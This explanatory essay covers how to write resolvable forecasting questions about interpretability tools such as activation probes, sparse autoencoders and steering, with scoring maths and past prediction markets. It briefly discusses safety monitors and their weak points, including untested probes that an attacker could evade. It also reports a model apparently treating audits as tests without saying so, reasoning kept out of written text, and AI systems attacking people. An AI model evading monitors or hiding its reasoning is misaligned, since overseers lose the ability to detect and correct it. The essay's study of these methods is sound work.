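# Forecasting whether interpretability tools enter production AI safety: how to write questions that can be resolved

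## The safety methods and documents that the forecasts are about

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use several kinds of methods to keep those models from causing harm. With some methods, developers examine a model's inputs and outputs, reward good answers and block bad ones. Interpretability researchers work with the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. People in the field disagree about how much of everyday safety work interpretability methods will take over. A forecasting question turns that disagreement into a claim with a date, and each side assigns it a probability.

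One example of a forecast is the claim that "production alignment in 2028 is still dominated by preference optimisation". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developer intends, and preference optimisation means training it towards outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, rate as better. In December 2028, a large developer might report that it trained its newest model on preference comparisons, as it had every earlier one. It might also report that a small classifier now reads the model's internal activity on each request and passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier, and that before release a team searched the same activity for signs that the model was hiding something.

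One informed reader scores the forecast as correct, because preference training shaped every answer the model gives, while the small classifier checks only for a narrow range of dangerous requests. Another scores it as wrong, because the developer's case for releasing the model depends on that classifier. The two readers agree on the facts but disagree about what "dominated", "production" and "alignment" mean. No scoring rule can reward an accurate forecaster until those words are defined.

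### Preference optimisation

The developer starts with a model that has already learned to continue text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or another model following written instructions, picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. The probability that answer A beats answer B is usually modeled as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88.

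The developer then uses reinforcement learning to update the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation, a later variant, trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model.

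None of these methods requires knowing what happens inside the network. Training does change the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model computes, but the developer chooses the changes by their effect on the output, not by what any part of the network does. Internals-based methods, by contrast, read or change weights or activations directly.

The case for interpretability tools starts with a weakness of preference training, which rewards a model that merely looks good to its raters as much as one that is good. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He grants that the answers can be informative but doesn't think anyone should rely on them.

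### Activation probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, a word or piece of a word. These are the activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay put. An activation probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on them, and in its simplest form it is one line of arithmetic:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length that the developer fits on labelled examples, b is a constant, and w · h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …. If p exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the input.

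Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, introduces the probe as "the dumbest possible technique" and illustrates it with a model of three neurons. Their average activations on material about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), which defines a direction in a three-dimensional space. If w is that list and b = −0.5, a new input with activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) has a weighted sum of 0.825 and a p of about 0.58. An input with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) has a p of about 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two.

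Real prompts contain many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine information from them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried several at Anthropic. They trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt worked badly, since a short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long, otherwise harmless text. A better probe scored each token separately and kept a running average in which the newest score counts for half and everything before it for the other half. The final score is the highest value this average reaches. Two neighbouring tokens that score 1, among a thousand that score 0, raise the running average to 0.75, whereas a plain average of the scores would be 0.002.

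Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running a model. An external classifier, a separate model that judges the text going in or out, has to process that text again, and using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. The running-average probe performed between a dedicated classifier that needed roughly 2% of the main model's computation and one that needed roughly 9%. The team put the probe's own share at 0.1%, but this figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

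Cunningham and colleagues also used the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where it screens everything and passes uncertain cases to a classifier that needs more compute. The cascade's average compute per harmless prompt is C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute used by the first and second classifiers and f is the fraction of harmless prompts that reach the second. If the second classifier uses as much compute as the main model and 5% of harmless prompts reach it, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute. In their tests, the best cascades reduced the compute used for classification more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

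Nobody had attacked the probes directly, a serious gap in these results that the team acknowledges. The team generated about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts by reworking a fixed set of dangerous biological questions. Another 2,500 came from people who were trying to break other models and did not know about the probes. The gap matters more in a cascade, because an attacker who learns to evade the low-compute first stage never reaches the stage that uses more compute.

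### Steering, features and circuits

Developers can also use the directions that probes read to steer a model. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction for some concept and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the concept, and a negative one weakens it. Anthropic's best-known demonstration, which Amodei recounts, was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which researchers had strengthened the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. It brought up the bridge whatever the topic of conversation.

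Finding good directions is the hard part, because single neurons rarely represent single concepts. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they are combined. In the blogger's toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

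A sparse autoencoder is a small network for undoing this mixture. It rewrites the activations h as a much longer list f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from f. The equations are f = ReLU(Wh + c) and h ≈ Df + d, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training finds W, D, c and d. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many entries at once. Researchers call each entry a feature, and each column of D gives a direction for steering. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

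Circuits are groups of features that feed into one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". A circuit-level intervention acts on specific parts whose role someone has identified, for example by suppressing only "Texas". When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

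Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders did not last. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, that a feature that seemed to mean "God" fired on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and that attempts to use the maps, for instance to detect lies, generally did no better than simpler methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A forecaster who had tied a 2028 question to sparse autoencoders during the excitement would now have a question about the success of one tool, although the dispute is about interpretability tools in general.

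### Where each method enters a model's life

Preference optimisation belongs to training. Once it ends, its effect sits in the weights, and nothing extra runs when a customer types a question.

Developers test a model between training and release, and at this stage they can use slow, expensive interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these, which were built at Anthropic. One copy of the model turns an activation into a text description, another turns the description back into an activation, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated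 a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output. The team checked those cases with independent methods, which was sensible because nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be faithful.

Live monitoring happens after release, while the model handles real requests. It has to be fast and inexpensive to be practical, which favours probes and small external classifiers. Steering could be used before or after release. Testers can weaken a concept in the model and watch how its behaviour changes, or a developer could leave the added vector in the running product.

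"Used in production" may describe a probe that scores every request, or an audit that a few researchers carried out once on a model that was later sold. Deciding where to draw the line requires looking at real deployments. Developers can also use one method without giving up another. Amodei compares success to a doctor who takes a scan, prescribes a drug and scans again, where interpretability is the scan and training is the drug. A developer could do all of this and still use preference optimisation for all its alignment training.

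### System cards

Outsiders learn about most of this from system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the cards for GPT-6.2 as covering whether the model gets around explicit restrictions, misleads users about obstacles, takes destructive or unauthorised actions, carries out unauthorised requests from other agents, or breaks OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. To measure alignment more broadly, OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and auditor agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave, but the document mentions no method that reads activations.

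The 5 May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a target of 1 October 2026 for systematic alignment assessments that would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". The results were to appear in system cards or in Anthropic's separate risk reports.

A forecaster who compared the two companies on these documents alone would conclude that one uses interpretability to assess its models and the other doesn't. That may be true, or the companies may differ only in what they chose to write down. In September 2026, Amodei conceded of his own company that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

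### Amodei's goal for 2027

Experts' forecasts can also contain undefined words. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately made a strong personal bet that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 statement is a company target with no probability attached.

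The target is hard to score as worded. "By 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last. "Most" needs a list of model problems to count against, and that list can't include problems nobody has discovered. "Reliably" needs a rate of misses and a rate of false alarms. The target also doesn't specify how much interpretability must contribute to the detection. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one succeeded, but only some of them used interpretability tools productively, and it is unclear whether that would count.

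Anthropic appears not to have declared the goal met, missed or withdrawn, and its roadmap of May 2026 does not list it. The closest thing to an answer is *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, which describes a change of direction. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a model's mechanisms, but has shifted substantially towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than its predecessors did, which weakens any monitor that only reads text. Another reason is a series of incidents whose causes the team has helped investigate, including attacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

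The two readers who disagree about the 2028 forecast could also disagree about this update. The sceptic sees a retreat from the ambition behind the 2027 goal, less than a month before its earliest possible deadline, and notes that explaining an incident afterwards is different from detecting a problem. The optimist sees interpretability becoming part of daily safety work because monitoring from the outside is getting harder. On the evidence so far, both are right, and Amodei's wording of the goal gives no way to decide between them.

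Anthropic has written a better goal, which is recorded in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its archive of past goals. The goal dates from February 2026 and concerns an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or exceed what all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds, could achieve together on chemical and biological weapons. The goal had a deadline of 1 January 2027, a stated confidence level of "moderate" and a test, which was a report on whether the internal findings were more substantial in aggregate than those from the bounty. Anthropic recorded it as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The company still judged its own work, and "more substantial in aggregate" leaves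 room for argument, but an outsider who doubted the verdict would at least know which two sets of findings to ask for.

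## What makes a forecasting question resolvable

Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks had a deadline and a test, but Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal. People who enter a forecasting tournament or bet on a prediction market have no reason to trust one another's judgement, so the question writer has to settle more in advance. The writer sets rules, called resolution criteria, that specify the event, the actors it concerns, the deadline, the evidence that counts, who decides the outcome (the resolver), and what happens if the evidence never appears.

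### The parts of a question

One part of the 2028 forecast is whether a large developer runs an activation probe on its customers' requests. To make this resolvable, the writer has to decide whether a probe that scores one request in a thousand counts, and whether the probe must be able to block anything. The writer also has to list the developers that count as large and specify how many of them must run a probe. If a forecaster gives each of three companies an independent 50% chance of running one, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%, and the chance that all three do is 12.5%.

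A deadline can also be ambiguous. If a developer runs a probe in March 2028 and drops it in June, a question about use "at any time in 2028" resolves yes, but one about use "on 31 December 2028" resolves no. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, advises writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to put the date and time zone in the question text. For evidence, it recommends figures that a reliable public source publishes regularly, plus an alternative in case that source disappears. The obvious source on probes is the developer's system card, but the writer could also allow a court filing or an employee's conference talk.

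Platforms differ in who resolves their questions. Metaculus leaves the decision to its own administrators and never to the question's author. According to *Mantic Monday*, an early-2026 column in Astral Codex Ten, the real-money market Kalshi has a staff member decide, while Polymarket, another real-money market, lets holders of a cryptocurrency vote and gives the losing voters' stakes to the winners.

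The last part is the fallback. If a developer stops publishing system cards in 2027, the question could resolve NO, pass to a second source, or be annulled, which means no one is scored on it. Forecasters need to know which outcome applies before they give a probability.

### The clairvoyance test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test checks whether a question's resolution criteria are complete. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could answer it without asking what the writer meant.

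Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that can't be resolved as written. Even someone who knew everything the AI will ever do couldn't answer it without a way to tell which goals its creators supplied. The usual remedy is to replace a broad question with several narrower ones. For example, "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes separate questions about the country's rank in the International Monetary Fund's GDP tables, the dollar's place among reserve currencies, and whether public debt passes 200% of GDP.

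The 2028 forecast about preference optimisation cannot be resolved as written because it does not define "dominated". Even a clairvoyant who knew every training run and every line of monitoring code would have to ask whether the word refers to computing time, budget, staff or the share of harmful answers that each method prevents.

A resolvable question must pass the clairvoyance test, but passing isn't enough. The clairvoyant can use information on a company's servers that a resolver can't see. She will also answer the question exactly as written, even if the wording doesn't capture what the writer meant to ask.

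### Ambiguity, spurious resolution and unobservable outcomes

An ambiguous question has several reasonable readings with different answers. The example in FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* is "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi company's expansion could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear who had won because "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" had no agreed meaning, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

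Relying on media reports to define a term doesn't always make a question easier to resolve. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, as judged by the consensus of media reports. According to *Mantic Monday*, most outlets at first refused to call his new jacket a suit, and the voters who decide the market's outcome ruled that it wasn't one. Over the following months, he kept wearing borderline outfits and the outlets began to use the word "suit". The voters changed their decision several times before settling on NO.

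A question can be clearly worded and still resolve because of an event its writer did not mean to count, a fault called spurious resolution. One question adapted from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, concerned whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill someone by 2018. The writer had in mind a clash between rival navies, but the question would also have resolved YES if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone. Likewise, a question about internals-based methods "in production" could resolve YES because a developer uses a probe to detect which language a customer is writing in.

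Participants can also cause a spurious resolution on purpose. When traders bet on which words would be said on an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, its chief executive read out the ones not yet said at the end of the call. AI developers could easily do something similar, since they write the system cards that would settle many of the questions about them.

An outcome is unobservable when the event is well defined but the resolver can't find out whether it happened. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a question on how much the Chinese government will spend in total on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. A clairvoyant could name the figure, but according to the list, China will probably not disclose it.

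It is often harder to show that something did not happen than to show that it did. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that a lack of reports is good evidence that the US has not attacked Greenland, because everybody would hear about it, but poor evidence that an obscure addition to a sanctions list has not been made. A developer's decision to install or remove a probe is much more like the sanctions addition, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that it didn't happen.

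Even published evidence can be lost when a web page or document is updated. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain grant awards on its website during a set period. One AI model resolved the question based on a "last updated" date that fell inside the period. A more careful model, under some instructions, looked up archived copies of the page from that period. Anthropic's safety roadmap exists in several dated versions, so anyone writing a question that relies on such a document should specify the version and keep a copy.

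### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, someone has to score the forecasts. The most common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of YES, and y is 1 if the question resolved YES and 0 if it resolved NO. A forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 after a YES and 0.81 after a NO. A forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 either way.

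Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The reason it works takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes the probability of YES is q, but reports r, expects a penalty of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when r = q. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes much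 more heavily.

### What faulty resolution costs

Honesty is the best policy towards whatever outcome the resolver records, and the record may be wrong. Let a be the chance that the question resolves YES when the true answer is NO, and b the chance that it resolves NO when the true answer is YES. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p, and who knows these error rates, should report the probability of a recorded YES. That can come about in two ways, since the event may happen and the resolver get it right, or it may not happen and the resolver get it wrong:

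report = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The difference between two forecasters' reports is 1 − a − b times the difference between their beliefs, because the constant term a cancels in the subtraction.

Suppose an optimist about interpretability gives the probe question a probability of 0.9 and a sceptic gives it 0.1, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.25. The optimist should report 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.69, and the sceptic 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.21. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48. If 0.9 is the right probability, the expected Brier penalties are as follows.

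| | Belief | Report under faulty resolution | Expected penalty, clean resolution | Expected penalty, faulty resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Sceptic | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The gap in penalties shrinks by the square of the factor, to 36% of its former size. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, which reflects the luck in each question, only falls from 0.48 to 0.44. Telling the forecasters apart with the same confidence therefore takes between six and seven times as many independent questions, and few disputes about AI safety will ever produce that many.

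An optimist who trusts the wording and reports 0.9 anyway does even worse, with an expected penalty of 0.26. A less informed forecaster who reports 0.6 has a lower expected penalty of 0.22, although with clean resolution the optimist's would have been 0.09 and the other forecaster's 0.18. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) addresses the same problem for measured quantities, where errors in the recorded data can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong forecast as the best.

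When a + b = 1, the report equals a regardless of what the forecaster believes, and the outcome carries no information. This would happen if the resolver tossed a coin, or if the resolver always answered NO because no developer ever published anything (a = 0, b = 1), even though the record in the second case could look orderly.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct the scores if the error rates are known. In the notation used here, with S₁ and S₀ for the ordinary penalties after a YES and a NO, the corrected penalty for a recorded YES is

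[(1 − a)S₁ − bS₀] / (1 − a − b)

and the formula for a recorded NO swaps a with b and S₁ with S₀. On average this gives the penalty that the true outcome would have given. The price is noise. A report of 0.9, which ordinarily costs 0.01 or 0.81, now costs −0.32 or 1.01, and the spread grows as a + b approaches 1. For questions about AI companies' safeguards, moreover, nobody knows a and b. Better wording and better evidence are the more practical fix.

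### Resolution councils and annulment

Some questions require judgement to resolve, however carefully they are written. A question writer can leave that judgement to a resolution council, a panel of experts who agree in advance to provide it. One early council for AI questions recruited volunteers with technical expertise. Its organisers wanted forecasters to see the exact wording of the request the panel would later receive.

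Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play superhuman Othello after learning only from games against itself. The technology probably arrived in time, but nobody bothered to build the program, so a literal resolver would answer NO. A council could instead judge whether it is 95% confident that a competent team could have built the program by 2020.

Councils can help resolve ambiguous questions and can reject a spurious YES, but they help much less when the outcome can't be observed. *AI safety forecasting questions* relies on a council's best estimate of China's spending, but experts without access to the figures would also be guessing. Forecasters would then be predicting the council's opinion, which is useful only to the extent that the opinion is accurate. Council members also shouldn't have a financial stake in the result. In a Polymarket vote over a US–Ukraine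 mineral deal, holders of YES timed their push for when the company's staff were out of the office, and they won with an argument that the voters had already rejected.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, go further in relying on opinion. In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organisers can score these predictions within days, even for questions about 2050, but two teams with the same blind spot would both score well. Karger and colleagues accept that such a score contains no objective truth, and they would give it weight only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or predicts things that people can check.

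If no verdict is defensible, the resolver can annul the question. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, mostly on policy, markets and world affairs, and other agents to resolve them in January 2026. The resolving agents annulled only 5. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions at random and concluded that 3 should have been annulled. The agents had annulled one of those 3. They had also resolved one question as NO that should have been YES, and another as YES that should have been NO.

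The team estimates that 3.9% of its questions need annulment, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus. This is weak evidence that the system beats human writers, because the interval just includes the Metaculus rate and the team had filtered its questions for easy resolution within three months. The causes of annulment are more useful to a question writer. In all three cases, data was missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and in the other two cases the named source did not publish the figures the question depended on.

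One error in each direction among 100 questions suggests that 1 − a − b is near 0.95, far better than the 0.6 in the worked example. But the expert checked verdicts against the wording, so a spurious YES, which fits the wording by definition, would have counted as correct.

Annulment can also distort forecasts. Suppose a question asks whether a developer uses probes, and is annulled if the developer doesn't publish a system card. Developers that use probes publish one 90% of the time, and those that don't use probes publish one 50% of the time. A forecaster who gives probe use a 50% chance should report 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%, because most of the annulled cases would have resolved NO.

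### Precision against relevance

The easiest questions to resolve are often the least important. *Mantic Monday* mentions a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would post in a week, while questions such as whether AI will be misaligned have no market because they take too long or are too hard to resolve. Karger and colleagues call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance.

The same arithmetic used for faulty resolution applies to this trade-off. Suppose people want to know whether internals-based methods will contribute substantially to keeping models safe by 2028, and the question uses a precise proxy: whether a system card mentions an activation probe. A card might mention one in 90% of the futures where the methods matter and in 60% of those where they don't, since a mention takes little effort. Even with a flawless resolver, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, so the factor 1 − a − b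 is only 0.3. Someone who starts at 50% should move only to 60% after a YES. A NO would be much more informative and should move them to 20%.

One forecaster tried to write a question on whether AI companies would break their own safety commitments, but found that many of the commitments were too vague to break. Google DeepMind's framework said the company "may" apply certain protections. OpenAI promised to "focus our efforts as a company" on the safety problem if a model reached the highest risk level, but could continue development that improved safety. Anthropic promised to make theft of its models by non-state attackers "unlikely", but did not say how unlikely or who would judge.

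The forecaster settled for a narrower question about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. The question was whether the trust would fill all the seats it could by the end of 2025, with two directors who had technical expertise in AI safety or security, and whether any credible report would say that employees did not know when the board could fire the chief executive. The forecaster considered this a modest question, but an outsider could check most of it.

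A second attempt kept the original subject and defined a commitment as any action that followed "will", "shall" or "commit to" in a company's framework and served as a condition for going ahead. The security promise was still hard to resolve, because to count it as broken, the forecaster would have needed credible reports that Anthropic's leaders thought theft was "not unlikely" and then made no attempt to improve security. A question writer can choose which promise to ask about but can't make the company's wording more exact.

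One partial solution is to start with a precise test and let a panel accept close equivalents. For example, a question about whether a neural network would score 70% on a school mathematics exam by 2021 could resolve YES if a network reached that score on a particular published set of problems. It could also resolve YES if experts were 95% sure either that a competent laboratory could reach that score or that a result on another test was equally impressive.

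Question writers can also spread the risk over several questions. Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of short-term indicators, each strongly related to the outcome people care about but only weakly related to the others, so that no single accident of wording decides the result. Choosing the indicators takes judgement. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with outstanding records, and drew out 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. They then rated each question by its "value of information", meaning how much its answer would help people judge whether AI will cause human extinction. In a similar exercise for interpretability, the optimist and the sceptic would each state, before 2028, how much a YES or a NO on each question would change their view.

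## Existing prediction-market questions on interpretability and how they resolved

Forecasters have bet on interpretability mostly on Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market and most bets are in a play currency called mana (Ṁ). If a share that pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES trades at Ṁ0.30, the market implies a 30% probability of YES. The person who creates a Manifold market normally also resolves it, which Metaculus doesn't allow. For markets still open, the latest archived prices are from before December 2026, and current prices may differ.

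### Markets that have resolved

In May 2024, before Anthropic published its study of the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, the researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things the paper might contain and gave each a probability. The paper included only the three he thought likely, one of which was an experiment in which people check whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent. His list became the basis for the Manifold question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* (SAEs are sparse autoencoders). A YES resolution required public evidence by 26 May 2025 that researchers had achieved at least eight of the ten on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet.

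Eighteen people traded on the market. Just after the deadline, the creator wrote "I am presuming this did not occur" and gave people a short time to argue otherwise. The market resolved NO on 2 June without an item-by-item check.

The NO resolution was probably right, because YES was always unlikely. Three items were done, and YES required five of the remaining seven. Casper had given those between 5% and 25% each, which implies a chance of about 1 in 1,600 if the seven were independent. His figures were for a single paper, though, while the market covered a year of work by the whole field. But even an optimist who gave each of the seven a 50% chance should have put YES at only 23%. The NO is therefore weak evidence about whether Casper or the optimist understood the field better. Someone who started at 50% on each view should move only to 56% on Casper's.

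Casper also wrote that two of his ten items would not really be interpretability. One was training a few extra weights on top of an autoencoder's features, and the other was checking whether a model loses unwanted abilities while the autoencoder is running. Both counted towards the eight. He thought several other items would be useful only if they could compete with ordinary methods, and it is unclear from the rules whether an achievement that couldn't compete would count.

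Manifold's *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable* attracted 84 traders and had much more careful definitions. The model's main purpose had to be helping people understand its inner workings. OpenAI had to publish interpretability benchmarks that could also be applied to other models, and the model had to perform competitively with language models up to two years older. For a YES, OpenAI or a major investor had to announce or confirm by the end of 2024 that OpenAI had released the weights publicly or shared them with an alignment-focused organisation, such as Anthropic or Redwood Research.

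The creator added an odd third outcome for credible evidence of a transfer, for instance from journalists or former employees, without official confirmation. In that case, the market would stay open for some months and then resolve at 50%. A share was therefore worth x + y/2, where x is the probability of an official announcement and y is the probability of credible evidence without one. A price of 10% could mean a 10% chance of an announcement or a 20% chance of credible but unconfirmed evidence.

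The rules also did not cover an unreported transfer, because NO required that no listed organisation had received the weights. In practice the market would have resolved NO, and a trader who had correctly bet that a transfer had happened would have lost.

Neither flaw seems to have affected the result. The closest candidate the traders discussed was OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, which one of them dismissed as a tool for debugging models. By the time the market was due to resolve, its creator's account no longer existed, and the rules did not cover that situation. A trader asked the site's moderators to step in, and the market resolved NO on 16 January.

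A third market had the cleanest resolution because it depended on a count. In December 2022, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was to resolve to the share of these problems that had existing work from before 2025. The creator named one online table as the source and another as the fallback, and said the market would be void if neither gave an answer.

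When the market opened in July 2023, the tables listed work on 12 problems. The final count was 29, or 14.5%, which the creator rounded down to 14% to match the fallback table. The Manifold market, with eight traders, had earlier been priced at 23%, equivalent to 46 problems.

Anyone could repeat this count, but it uses a weaker standard than the title implies. The title uses the word "solved", while the rules require only "existing work", which could be a weak first attempt. The count would also miss good work that nobody added to the tables.

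### Markets that depend on one person's judgement

Manifold's *AI honesty #3* is about whether interpretability tools for detecting when an AI is being deceptive will exist by 2027. That date is as ambiguous here as in Amodei's goal. The creator had no clear definition of "deceptive" and made finding one part of the question. It resolves YES only if someone publishes a working definition and someone builds tools that detect what it covers. The creator promised to be fairly lax and to accept a definition that captures even 40% of what people usually mean by the word.

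One trader described a model that writes out reasoning that supposedly explains its answer, although a different prompt would have produced different reasoning and a different answer. The trader asked whether a tool that identified this would qualify, but the creator declined to define deception example by example. Another trader pointed out that unreliable detection is already easy. The creator replied that a tool that caught 30% of deceptions with almost no false alarms would be enough and one that caught 1% would not, but didn't say where between them the threshold lay. A third trader didn't want to trade until the terms were clearer.

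The last archived price was 48%, with 17 traders. Someone could arrive at that figure by being confident about the tools but doubtful about the definition, or the reverse. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers the whole site and is little help in judging a small market whose central term is undefined.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI safety, created the most heavily traded of these markets, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...*. It resolves YES if someone finds a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, before the rise of deep learning. Yudkowsky started from a paper that claimed to have found where a model stored the Eiffel Tower's location, and to have edited it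 so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Such a finding would not count, because early AI researchers could write that kind of fact into their programs by hand. A map of spatial coordinates would not count either, and neither would a standard statistical method that a model had rediscovered.

Yudkowsky's personal judgement decides the outcome, and traders have tried to predict it in the comments. One pointed to a paper that reverse-engineered a new optimisation algorithm from a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Another suggested a study of how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which person or object, and a fellow trader replied that old symbolic AI already did this with expressions such as "lives(Alice,Paris)". A researcher thinking of producing a qualifying result asked for the simplest behaviour that would count if somebody fully understood it.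 Yudkowsky answered "Being able to talk like a person", and the researcher asked for something narrower.

Yudkowsky sold his shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That removes the financial motive, but his reputation is still at stake because he wrote the market to express his own prediction that nobody would get "any inkling" of how language models outdo the AI of 2006.

The last archived price was 11%, with 802 traders and Ṁ470,000 in bets. Another copy of the Manifold page shows 26% and Ṁ400,000 in bets. The total can only grow, so the lower price is probably the later one. The price combines the probability of a qualifying discovery with the probability that Yudkowsky would accept it if it happened. A trader who put each at one in three would also arrive at 11%. The deadline is the end of December 2026.

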